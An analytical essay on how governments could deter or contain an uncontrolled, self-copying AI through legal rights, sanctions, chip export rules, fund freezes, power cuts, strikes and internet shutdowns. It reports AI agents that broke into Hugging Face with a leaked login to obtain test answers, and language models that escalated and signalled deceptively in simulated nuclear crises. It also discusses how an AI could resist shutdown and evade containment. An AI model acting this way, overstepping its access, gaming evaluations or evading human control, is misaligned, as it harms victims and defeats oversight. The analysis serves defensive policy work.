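The harm term *C* may be close to zero for an uncontrolled AI that owns nothing and has copies elsewhere. If twenty copies are working towards the same goal and the authorities stop one, the AI loses a twentieth of its capacity until it makes another copy. Human criminals are different because imprisonment harms them even if others continue the same crimes.

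An AI with only one copy might have a lot to lose, at least if it needs to keep running to achieve its goal. But hardly any government would sincerely promise to leave it running if it stopped attacking, because a government that had found the only copy of an AI that breaks into computers would want to shut it down however it behaved afterwards. If the AI expects this, *m* is as large as *a*, and the threat gives it no reason to stop.

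The gain, *g*, can be just as hard to estimate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July wanted the answers to a test, though anyone watching would probably have guessed that they wanted money, secrets or a way to tamper with other people's models. Many of them already had the answer they needed but kept going for days because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found it. According to OpenAI, this did not improve their scores. Deterrence depends on the gain that the attacker expects, even when, as here, that gain does not exist.

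### Giving an AI something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose a way round this problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage done to them. They are thinking of systems at least as capable as people, which can carry out long plans to pursue goals people may not share. Corporations already have these rights, and the argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

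Under present law, an AI is its company's property. If the AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company has an incentive to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI has reason to resist, because being switched off or reprogrammed would prevent it from achieving its goals. Its resistance gives the company, and eventually the government, more reason to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Attacking here means trying to destroy the other side or permanently take away its power. Some invented payoffs illustrate the game, with the humans' payoff first.

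| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, the humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking back and 0 by not attacking. The humans therefore do better by attacking in either case. The same is true of the AI, so both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace.

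Threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little to change this because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, it already expects people to switch it off. In the notation above, *m* is nearly equal to *a*. They also reject a simple right not to be shut down arbitrarily, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable, and because it would make the AI better off only by making people worse off.

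Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. For instance, people might give an AI computing time to use as it likes in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach the victim would no longer exist to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, and after enough of them each side would lose future income by attacking.

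In the table, trade adds some amount *t* to both payoffs when both keep the peace. Once *t* is more than 2, keeping the peace is the best reply to a peaceful opponent. Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, however, so each side needs some confidence in the other. If *x* is the chance that the other side will keep the peace, then doing the same is better when *x*(3 + *t*) > 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or

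*x* > 1/(*t* − 1).

The proposal's appeal is that the more the two sides can gain from trade, the less they need to trust each other. Each side has to think peace is at least slightly more likely than not when trade is worth 3, but a chance of peace just over one in ten is enough when trade is worth 11.

Property would also make ordinary threats work better. A court could fine an AI that had lawful savings, and the AI would have reason to obey the law to keep them. Salib and Goldstein therefore regard these rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AIs. An uncontrolled AI with stolen cryptocurrency would not have this reason to obey, because the authorities would take the money as soon as they found it, whatever the AI did next.

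Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still occur. Their argument depends on people having something to sell, which they expect to last longer than many people think because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by paying them to do the tasks where its lead is smallest, since this frees it for more valuable work. But this holds only while human help costs the AI less than running another copy of itself to do the same work. If computing became very cheap, *t* could fall towards zero.

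A more worrying objection is that trade would also make the AI more powerful. Money buys chips, electricity and human helpers, which Karnofsky's AIs need to put themselves beyond the authorities' reach. If trade worth 3 to each side also raised the AI's payoff for a surprise attack from 5 to 7, peace would give it only 6, and it would do better to attack. Bostrom's argument that a weak AI has reason to behave well until it is strong also applies. Years of honest trading would be good evidence that the AI had found trade worthwhile so far, but weaker evidence that it always would.

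Copies also make it harder to assign legal liability. If a thousand copies of an AI share a goal and one breaks a contract, a court has to decide whether all of them owe the damages. If only the copy that broke the contract is liable, the others could let it go bankrupt and carry on. Companies do something similar with subsidiaries, but an AI could probably create new copies more easily than a company can set up subsidiaries.

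Even if these objections have good answers, the proposal would be of little use to a government already under attack. Granting an AI legal rights in return for stopping would reward it for attacking, and other AIs might notice. The rights might do more to keep an AI from attacking in the first place.

### How language models respond to threats in simulated crises

The condition for deterrence assumes that the attacker weighs costs and gains. An AI might instead become more aggressive when threatened, and there is some experimental evidence that models do this when playing a role. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

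On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint and attack. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from Kahn's, that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options without numbers and had to judge which were more severe. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a harsher one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

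Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. When both sides found each other's threats credible, the conflict sped up. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. In Tantalus, the game with human players, by contrast, some people dropped a planned attack after receiving a threat.

The results also depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, Claude won every game against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude won a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. He also cites earlier research by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were considerably more aggressive than national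 security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was described.

If a deadline can change a model's behaviour this much, it is risky to predict from these games how the model would behave outside a game. The models were playing national leaders, and had presumably learned how such leaders behave from histories, novels and strategy books, in which backing down is often a disgrace. An AI hacking for its own purposes does not have a country and reputation to defend or a game to win, as these leaders did, unless it thinks of itself in such terms. No opponent threatened the model itself, for example with shutdown. The sample is also small, at twenty-one games between three models, and the models are no longer the newest.

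The games do provide evidence about a different danger, which is that a language model may recommend escalation if officials ask it how to answer a threat. Two governments using similar models could then drive each other to escalate further.

The Hugging Face agents are a better source on how an AI itself behaves, because they were pursuing their own task on real computers. OpenAI published extracts from their written reasoning. In one, an agent describes using a leaked login against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and says it could be risky, but then returns to the goal of finding the solution. The agents went on to break in, so recognising that they were probably breaking a rule was not enough to stop them. Nobody had threatened them, so the incident can't show whether a threat would have worked.

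The agents did respond to each other. When one asked the rest to hold off while it prepared its next step, they waited. A defender who could have passed off a message as coming from one of the agents might have delayed them without any threat, although more careful agents would presumably check who had sent it.

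## Legal and economic answers

A court can't send software to prison, and under present law an AI owns nothing that a court could take as a fine, though giving AIs legal rights might change this. Legal and economic measures therefore have to work through the people and companies that the AI depends on: its developers, the companies that host it, the firms that move its money, the suppliers of its chips and anyone who runs errands for it. All of them have something to lose, so a threat can influence them even if it would not influence the AI. For example, the threat of prosecution can deter a cloud company from hosting an AI, and the AI is disabled when the company switches it off.

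The table lists the main measures, mostly as they work in the United States. The times are rough.

| Measure | Who acts | Under what power | How fast | What the AI loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | The host | Its contract with the customer | Minutes | The copies on that host |
| Court order to a host | Police, or a victim who sues | Criminal or civil law | Hours to weeks | The same copies, and the secrecy of its files |
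| Identity checks | Cloud companies | Export rules or other regulation | Before the AI rents anything | Anonymous access to computers |
| Freezing money | Banks, exchanges and coin issuers | Court orders and sanctions | Minutes to weeks, once somebody finds the money | The means to pay |
| Sanctions on helpers | The Treasury | Emergency economic powers | Weeks to months | Helpers who fear the same treatment |
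| Suing or prosecuting developers | Victims and prosecutors | Liability and criminal law | Years | Usually nothing directly |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Export regulations | Months to years | Future supplies of chips |

### Closing down the hosts

The fastest measure, which requires no government action, is for the cloud company to suspend the account. A company that finds an uncontrolled AI on its machines can usually do this at once under its own terms of service. If the company refuses, or if the police want evidence, a judge can order it to disconnect the machines and preserve the disks.

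In October 2020, a federal court in Virginia gave Microsoft an order of this kind against TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft reported that it and its partners soon disabled 62 of the 69 control servers they had first identified. The criminals brought 59 more online, and Microsoft had all but one of them disabled. TrickBot still operated until early 2022.

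Emergency powers can be quicker because they don't need a judge's approval. The main American law of this kind, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president freeze property and ban transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the threat must come at least substantially from outside the country, as appeals court judge Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The act therefore might not cover an AI that escaped from a company in California to servers in Texas.

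Whether these measures are fast enough depends on how quickly the AI spreads. Let *T* be the average number of days that a copy runs before somebody shuts it down, and *r* the number of new working copies that it makes per day. An average copy makes *rT* others in its lifetime, and the AI eventually dies out if *rT* is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for infections. Suppose that each copy makes another every ten days, so *r* is 0.1, and that shutting a copy down by court order takes 14 days, so *T* is 14. Then *rT* is 1.4 and the AI keeps spreading. Halving either number would bring *rT* down to 0.7. Two weaker measures, one reducing *r* and the other *T*, could also bring it below 1 together even if neither could alone.

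An AI can copy its files in minutes or hours, so *r* depends mostly on how fast it can get suitable computers. Checking identities and freezing funds could help slow this down.

### Checking customers and freezing money

Banks have had to verify their customers' identities for decades, but the equivalent rules for cloud computing are newer and patchier. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. A narrower duty came in January 2026 with new conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China and Macau. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's summary, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the buyer must vet its own customers and prevent unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The conditions are aimed at blacklisted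 companies and foreign armies, but the same checks would make it harder for an AI to rent chips under an invented name.

Freezing money works best when a company controls access to the AI's funds. A bank can block an account. The issuer of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that a company promises to exchange for a fixed sum such as one dollar, can usually freeze the coins at a particular address, and a 2025 US law requires American issuers to be able to do so. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether this way, because whoever has the private key, which works like a password, can spend them.

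Freezing part of an AI's money may not limit it much if a lot remains. Suppose a server that can run one copy of an AI costs $500 a day. An AI with $100,000 could run one copy for 200 days or 20 copies for ten days, so losing half its money would matter a lot. But the freeze after the Binance theft still left the thieves with more than $3 billion, enough to pay for about 16,000 of these servers for a year.

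### Helpers and developers

Sanctions can reach people the police can't arrest. In a 2015 order that Willett quotes, President Obama authorised the Treasury to block the property of anyone who gives "financial, material, or technological support" to certain cyberattacks. The order covers support for the attacks themselves, so the Treasury could apparently sanction a helper without first naming a person or government as the attacker, which would be useful against an AI. But sanctions would deter an American businessman more than a criminal with no bank account abroad.

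Developer liability mainly helps prevent an escape. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to spend more on security, but by the time a court awards damages, the AI may have been loose for years. In its 2023 cyber strategy, the Biden administration sought to make developers liable for insecure software. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) describes the current strategy as a departure from that approach. The EU, by contrast, is expanding liability. Under a revised directive that applies from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so people injured by a defective AI can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

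Liability could also give a company that faces ruinous claims a reason to keep quiet about an escape. That silence could make an attack harder to attribute, since attribution of the Hugging Face breach depended on OpenAI recognising its own agents. Lower damages for companies that report an escape within hours would reduce this problem, but victims would receive less compensation.

### Tornado Cash

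The American government has tried to sanction software that nobody controlled. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, in a pool and receive a secret key that lets them later withdraw the same sum to a different address. If enough people use the pool, an outsider can't match withdrawals to deposits. Each pool is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain (a public ledger kept by many computers) that runs automatically when somebody uses it. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools, and since then nobody has been able to alter or remove them.

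On 8 August 2022, the Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address, because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through the service. The office named no individuals, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) points out. The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash was an organisation and the smart contracts were its property. Six users with innocent reasons for wanting privacy sued. One had used the service to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

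A district court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but the appeals court reversed the ruling on 26 November 2024. The 1977 act lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property can be owned and that owners can normally exclude others from it, but that nobody can exclude anybody from the unchangeable pools, so they were not property. The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature", but Willett answered that the definition covers only things that somebody can own. The district court had compared the pools to vending machines, but according to Venable, the appeals court rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner.

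The Treasury did not appeal. It lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues" (quoted in WorldECR, *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025).

The ruling has limited reach. It binds federal courts in only three states, and Willett suggested that Congress might update the law. According to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, the Treasury later argued that the court had not decided whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" or whether its changeable contracts were property. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the reasoning would probably not protect the many similar projects that keep some control over their software. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that building in a way to upgrade a contract may expose it to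 sanctions, which gives developers an incentive to release code that nobody can correct.

Courts could still convict the people who developed or ran mixers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a Tornado Cash developer, to 64 months in prison, according to Unlock Blockchain. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. An appeals court also upheld the conviction of the man who ran Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

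### What the sanctions did to the software

While the sanctions on Tornado Cash lasted, they greatly reduced its use but did not stop the program from working. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, found that transactions fell by about 72 per cent and stayed low. But the total amount on deposit later rose above its earlier level in every pool except the one for the largest sums. Willett noted that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

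Brownworth and colleagues also studied the businesses that process transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. "Builders" select transactions and assemble them into blocks, and "proposers" choose which block to add to the ledger. Users reacted most strongly to the sanctions, builders less and proposers least. Blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees on average, so those who kept processing them did not do so for money. After the district court's ruling in 2023, some large builders began to leave these transactions out, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still included them. Ethereum was designed so that nobody could censor it, but these transactions had come to depend heavily on two businesses that a government could have pressured.

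This evidence is encouraging for sanctions in general but less so for sanctions against an AI, because the strongest reaction came from users who feared punishment. If the AI is the user, that effect disappears and only the weaker cooperation of businesses further away remains.

The ruling would protect an AI's funds less than it protected the pools. Ether in a wallet can be owned, because the holder of the key can keep everyone else from spending it. But the government would still have to find an owner whom the sanctions law covers, and an AI is neither a foreign country nor a national of one. Stolen money still belongs to the victims, but it might be unclear who owns money that the AI earned. American prosecutors can avoid this problem through civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property and does not have to identify its owner. Even if they won, they would still have to find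 the private key on a seized machine, or wait until the money reached a company that could freeze it.

The AI's own files also differ from the pools because whoever controls the machine can delete them. But if the AI put its money into an unchangeable contract that paid anyone who supplied a particular service, the contract could keep paying after the authorities had shut down every copy of the AI. By Willett's reasoning, the Treasury could not block the contract, although prosecutors could still pursue people who knowingly did illegal work for the money.

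### The chip rule of November 2026

Chips are easier to control than money because few companies make the best ones and they have to be physically shipped. But for years, American export law mostly covered the chips themselves, not their remote use. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS, had concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could rent one in Malaysia. BIS (2026) announced a new rule to prevent customers from getting round the restrictions this way, and it took effect on 19 November.

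Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Chips in linked data centres are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them. The rule also applies to transfers of chips that are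 already abroad, if they are for such a use.

Businesses reacted quickly to the rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from 5 December, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had since delayed or cancelled. The firm's data also showed that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, probably several hundred thousand or more, had reached China. Export law can evidently change what large companies do, but a determined buyer can still get a lot of hardware.

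An uncontrolled AI would mostly fall outside this rule, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. It would not cover a shell company in Delaware, or an AI that rented small amounts from many unrelated operators. If each copy needed eight H100s, 94 copies would fit under the threshold at a single data centre. The rule also removed the Biden administration's export category for certain models' weights, which BIS had already said it would not enforce.

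Licensing would also be too slow for an emergency. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. At the copying rate in the earlier example, one AI copy could make nine more in that time. Export controls also do little about chips that are already running. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS told legitimate data-centre operators in May 2026 that its guidance did not require them to stop using chips they had already installed.

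A version aimed at uncontrolled AI would limit how many chips customers could rent based on how well the operator knew them, wherever they were based. Anyone could rent a few chips, but somebody who wanted hundreds would have to appear in person and explain what the chips were for. This would burden honest customers, and an AI could still avoid the check by renting only a few chips.

### Letting private firms disrupt attackers

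*Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that President Trump signed on 6 March 2026, gave officials 120 days to write a plan for dismantling foreign criminal organisations that commit cybercrime. Governments have far fewer people watching computer networks than companies do, and the plan had to explain how the government would use security companies' knowledge and technical skills to trace and disrupt the attackers. The order also threatens countries that tolerate such crime with sanctions, trade penalties, visa restrictions, cuts in foreign aid and the expulsion of complicit diplomats.

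American law had long barred companies from "hacking back", or breaking into their attackers' computers. A presidential memorandum of 12 August went further than the March order. It directs the government to authorise vetted companies to spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal hackers under federal oversight (Cooley, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*, 2026). Each operation needs federal approval (Mitchell, *Trump Deputizes Private Companies for Offensive Cyber Strikes Against Foreign Criminals*, 2026), and companies may not target hackers directed by a state (Stanciuc, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, 2026).

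The best argument for the programme is that private companies own most of the internet's infrastructure and employ many of the people who understand attacks on it. But *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings that the programme could lead to escalation and mistaken attribution. A company might mistake an intelligence service for a gang, or attack an innocent customer's computer that a gang had hijacked. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) describes the legal questions for participants as novel. An American permit, for example, would not protect an employee from arrest in the country whose computers the company had broken into. CNN called the companies "cyber privateers", after the private ships that governments once licensed to raid enemy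 trade. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) notes that the companies' pay is still undecided. Paying them for each operation would reward them for finding more targets.

An uncontrolled AI fits the programme badly because it is neither a foreign criminal group nor a state's hackers, and approval for each operation takes time. More importantly, hacking back keeps the contest in the domain where the AI is stronger, and the AI might break into the contractor's systems and take its tools. Companies can probably do more by acting on their own property. A cloud provider can disconnect its own customer without a hacking licence, though a promise of immunity for honest mistakes might make it less hesitant.

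### How these measures fail

Uncooperative countries are the most familiar problem. If one in ten of the AI's copies is in a country where no court will close it, *T* has no limit for that copy, and it can replace the others indefinitely. Investigators would see closures succeed elsewhere while the AI's activity hardly fell, and they would increasingly trace its remaining connections to a few countries that did not answer their requests. The penalties in the March order might persuade such a government, but they are unlikely to do so within days.

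Identity checks don't stop an attacker who uses a real customer's stolen login details. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through an application belonging to somebody else. Hosts that suspended hijacked accounts would be cutting off genuine businesses, some of which would be complaining about bills for computers they had never rented. More paperwork at sign-up would not help, but a new check whenever a customer suddenly wanted far more computing power could.

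If the AI has money outside the regulated system, it can keep paying for its servers even if banks and exchanges obey every freezing order. The public ledger might show funds moving from stablecoins into ether and then into a mixer. An AI could also write software in exchange for the use of a server, in which case investigators would find no record of payment for that server.

Threats of prosecution don't deter helpers who don't know the threats apply to them. Somebody who receives parcels or opens accounts for an employer they have only met online may think it is an ordinary job. Evidence of this would be a series of arrests in which the suspects were plainly astonished, knew nothing useful, and were replaced within a week. Prosecuting such helpers more harshly would achieve little. Publishing the job advertisements and describing the work might achieve more, because people could recognise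 what they were being asked to do.

Slow procedures are the easiest failure to measure, because officers would arrive with valid orders at machines the AI had already left. The share of such visits would rise as the AI learned what to expect. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Traditional requests between governments often take months. Courts could save time by keeping a judge on call and approving the wording of orders in advance. Even with faster procedures, a drop in sightings of the AI would be ambiguous, because an AI that was hiding would look much like one that was dying out.

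## Physical answers: power cuts, network shutdowns and strikes

A power cut can stop an uncontrolled AI even if its host ignores court orders and nobody has found the AI's money. But the authorities need to know where the AI is running. If they know which building it is in, they can cut power to that building and do fairly little other harm. If they know only the country, or not even that, they have to switch off much more, nearly all of which people need.

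### Cutting off a data centre

The mildest physical measure is to isolate a data centre by disconnecting its external network cables. An AI inside keeps running, so investigators can study it, but it can't attack anyone, send its files elsewhere or receive messages from other copies. This works only if engineers find every link, including the spare ones and the separate connection that staff use for remote repairs.

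Cutting the power stops the AI, but it also clears the computers' working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the AI was doing. Somebody then has to erase or remove the disks before the power comes back, or the AI may start up again.

In a power cut, a data centre runs on batteries for a few minutes until its diesel generators start, and the generators often have fuel for a day or more. If an electricity company disconnects the site, this may therefore have no effect until the fuel runs out. Some newer sites generate their own electricity from gas and hardly need the grid.

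So people have to go to the site and switch off both supplies. An ordinary fire service in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had the ability and authority to do this on 1 March 2026, after an Iranian attack set fire to a large Amazon data centre. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, firefighters shut off the mains and the generators, and Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

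It is less clear who could give the same order because of an AI. The owner can always switch off its own building. In the United States, the energy secretary can issue emergency orders to protect the electricity grid after the president declares a grid security emergency. That authority would probably cover an AI attacking the grid, but perhaps not one attacking banks. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for disconnecting them, but legislators intended it for electricity shortages.

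In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no common way for governments and companies to recognise one. They recommend that AI developers write escalation procedures and practise them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and keep track of computing resources. The tracking probably matters most for a power cut, because an order to disconnect computers can't be carried out unless someone knows where they are.

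Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. For the latter, he recommends immediate spending on resilience to limit what an AI could attack. A government can't easily tell in advance which kind it will face, so it has reason to prepare for both.

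Cutting off a data centre mainly harms its other customers, whom the owner can at least list beforehand. Investigators who are already watching the AI's attacks should easily see if the cut has failed. An end to the attacks at the moment of the cut is good evidence that the engineers had the right building. If the attacks continue from an address in another country, there was at least one more copy. The hardest result to interpret is a pause of several days followed by new attacks, because the AI could have restarted from a disk that somebody missed or been running elsewhere all along.

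### Switching off robots and vehicles

An AI that has taken over drones, robots or driverless cars can injure people directly, and stopping the machines removes that ability even if the AI survives. Companies that run large fleets can usually send their machines a command to stop. The command is fast, but it travels through the company's own software, so it works well when the AI has hijacked a few cars but not when it has broken into the control centre.

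In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. A whole fleet can come off the roads this quickly when the company controls it and is willing to obey.

Cutting the power to charging points requires no software and would eventually stop the battery-powered machines, provided that they had nowhere else to charge. A small drone can fly for perhaps half an hour and a walking robot can work for a few hours, while an electric car may last a day or more. The machines could still do harm until their batteries ran out, and a power cut wouldn't stop a lorry with a full tank of diesel.

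Stopped machines also get in the way. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had failed, and the company suspended its service. If a city stopped every such vehicle at once, they could block its ambulances. The players in Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercise had no way to stop only the dangerous machines.

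A machine's failure to obey a stop command would be harder to notice if the control room's screens showed every car as parked while the cars were still moving. Operators would have to send someone outside to check whether the cars had stopped.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

A government can't send engineers into a data centre in a hostile country, but it may be able to bomb one. Nobody is known to have done this to stop an AI, and a strike on another state's AI project could start a war. Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, provide some evidence of the physical effects such a strike would have.

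Iran struck Amazon's data centres in retaliation for the American and Israeli bombing campaign that had begun the day before, not in response to a cyberattack. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

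AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions. Each region has at least three "availability zones", all within 100 km of each other but far enough apart that a fire or power failure in one should not affect the others. Drones hit two facilities in the UAE directly, and a third drone landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). Two of the three zones in the UAE were seriously impaired. The third zone kept working, but some of its services were also affected because they depended on the other two, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

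Besides the damage from the explosions, AWS lost power, and water from the firefighting ruined more equipment. Kahn adds that data centres' cooling units, generators and gas turbines stand in the open, so an attacker can disable a centre without hitting the server halls. The centres' fences and guards are meant to keep out intruders on foot.

Three large UAE banks and two payment companies reported outages, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery service Careem went down (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Christian, an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography, describes the disruption as regional and global, while Chan calls it localised and limited. Chan's description seems more accurate, because every company Christian names was operating in the Gulf, and AWS could tell its customers to move to Europe, America or Asia.

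Recovery took much longer than the first reports suggested. On 3 March, AWS was making progress at the UAE sites. In April, the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

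A few drones can therefore put data centres out of use for more than six months. But customers permanently lost only data they had stored nowhere else. Haranas quotes AWS as saying that most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. An AI with a second copy of itself elsewhere could do the same. Many banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf had to wait because they were legally barred from moving their data abroad. An uncontrolled AI would be unlikely to respect such a law, so it might recover faster than they did.

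An AI may have more trouble than a bank finding spare capacity. Mike Chapple, an IT professor whom Chan interviewed, said that AWS could easily absorb the loss of one data centre, but that losing several in a zone might leave too little capacity for the work. The chips that run large AI models are scarcer than ordinary servers, and Justin Copie, whose company resells Amazon's services, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce. Bombing an AI's data centre might therefore slow the AI for some time even if it had copies of its files, especially if it had to rent or steal replacement capacity in small amounts.

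A strike also destroys the evidence of whether it worked. Engineers can examine the disks in a building they have isolated, but after a fire they may never learn whether the AI was there. Later strikes may also be harder. By September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### Three ways to shut down the internet

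If an AI has copies that nobody has found, the authorities might shut down the internet to try to keep the copies from spreading and working together. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines this option and two others, creating an electromagnetic pulse with nuclear weapons and using other AI systems to attack the AI. Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out alone, quickly and worldwide. He assumes the AI is spreading around the globe and threatens a catastrophe, since nobody would consider such measures for anything less.

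One way to shut down the internet is to stop its routing. The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, each of which uses the border gateway protocol to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If all the biggest backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the American government would need simultaneous control of nearly all of those companies, and most are probably based outside the United States. Automatic monitoring would also detect the change and might reverse it. Vermeer also considers revoking the digital certificates used by a more secure version of the protocol, but few networks have adopted that version.

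The government might manage a smaller shutdown. Vermeer thinks that forcing only the American backbone companies to withdraw their route announcements could isolate the United States from the rest of the internet. This would be worth considering if the AI's copies were all still inside the country, or all outside it.

A second target is the domain name system, which converts names people can remember into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers this the most tractable of the three routes. Most lookups would fail only about a day after a shutdown, because other servers keep copies of the root servers' information.

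But an AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly, which most people can't do because they never see them. Shutting down the name system would therefore harm the defenders more than a capable AI, whereas a change of domain should harm the AI more.

The remaining route is to disconnect the cables. Networks exchange traffic at more than a thousand buildings worldwide, and more than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Data centres in one Virginia county carried an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of internet traffic in 2016. But large companies have private cables that bypass the exchanges, and satellites and connections within each country would keep working. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of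 sites, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to do quickly enough to be useful.

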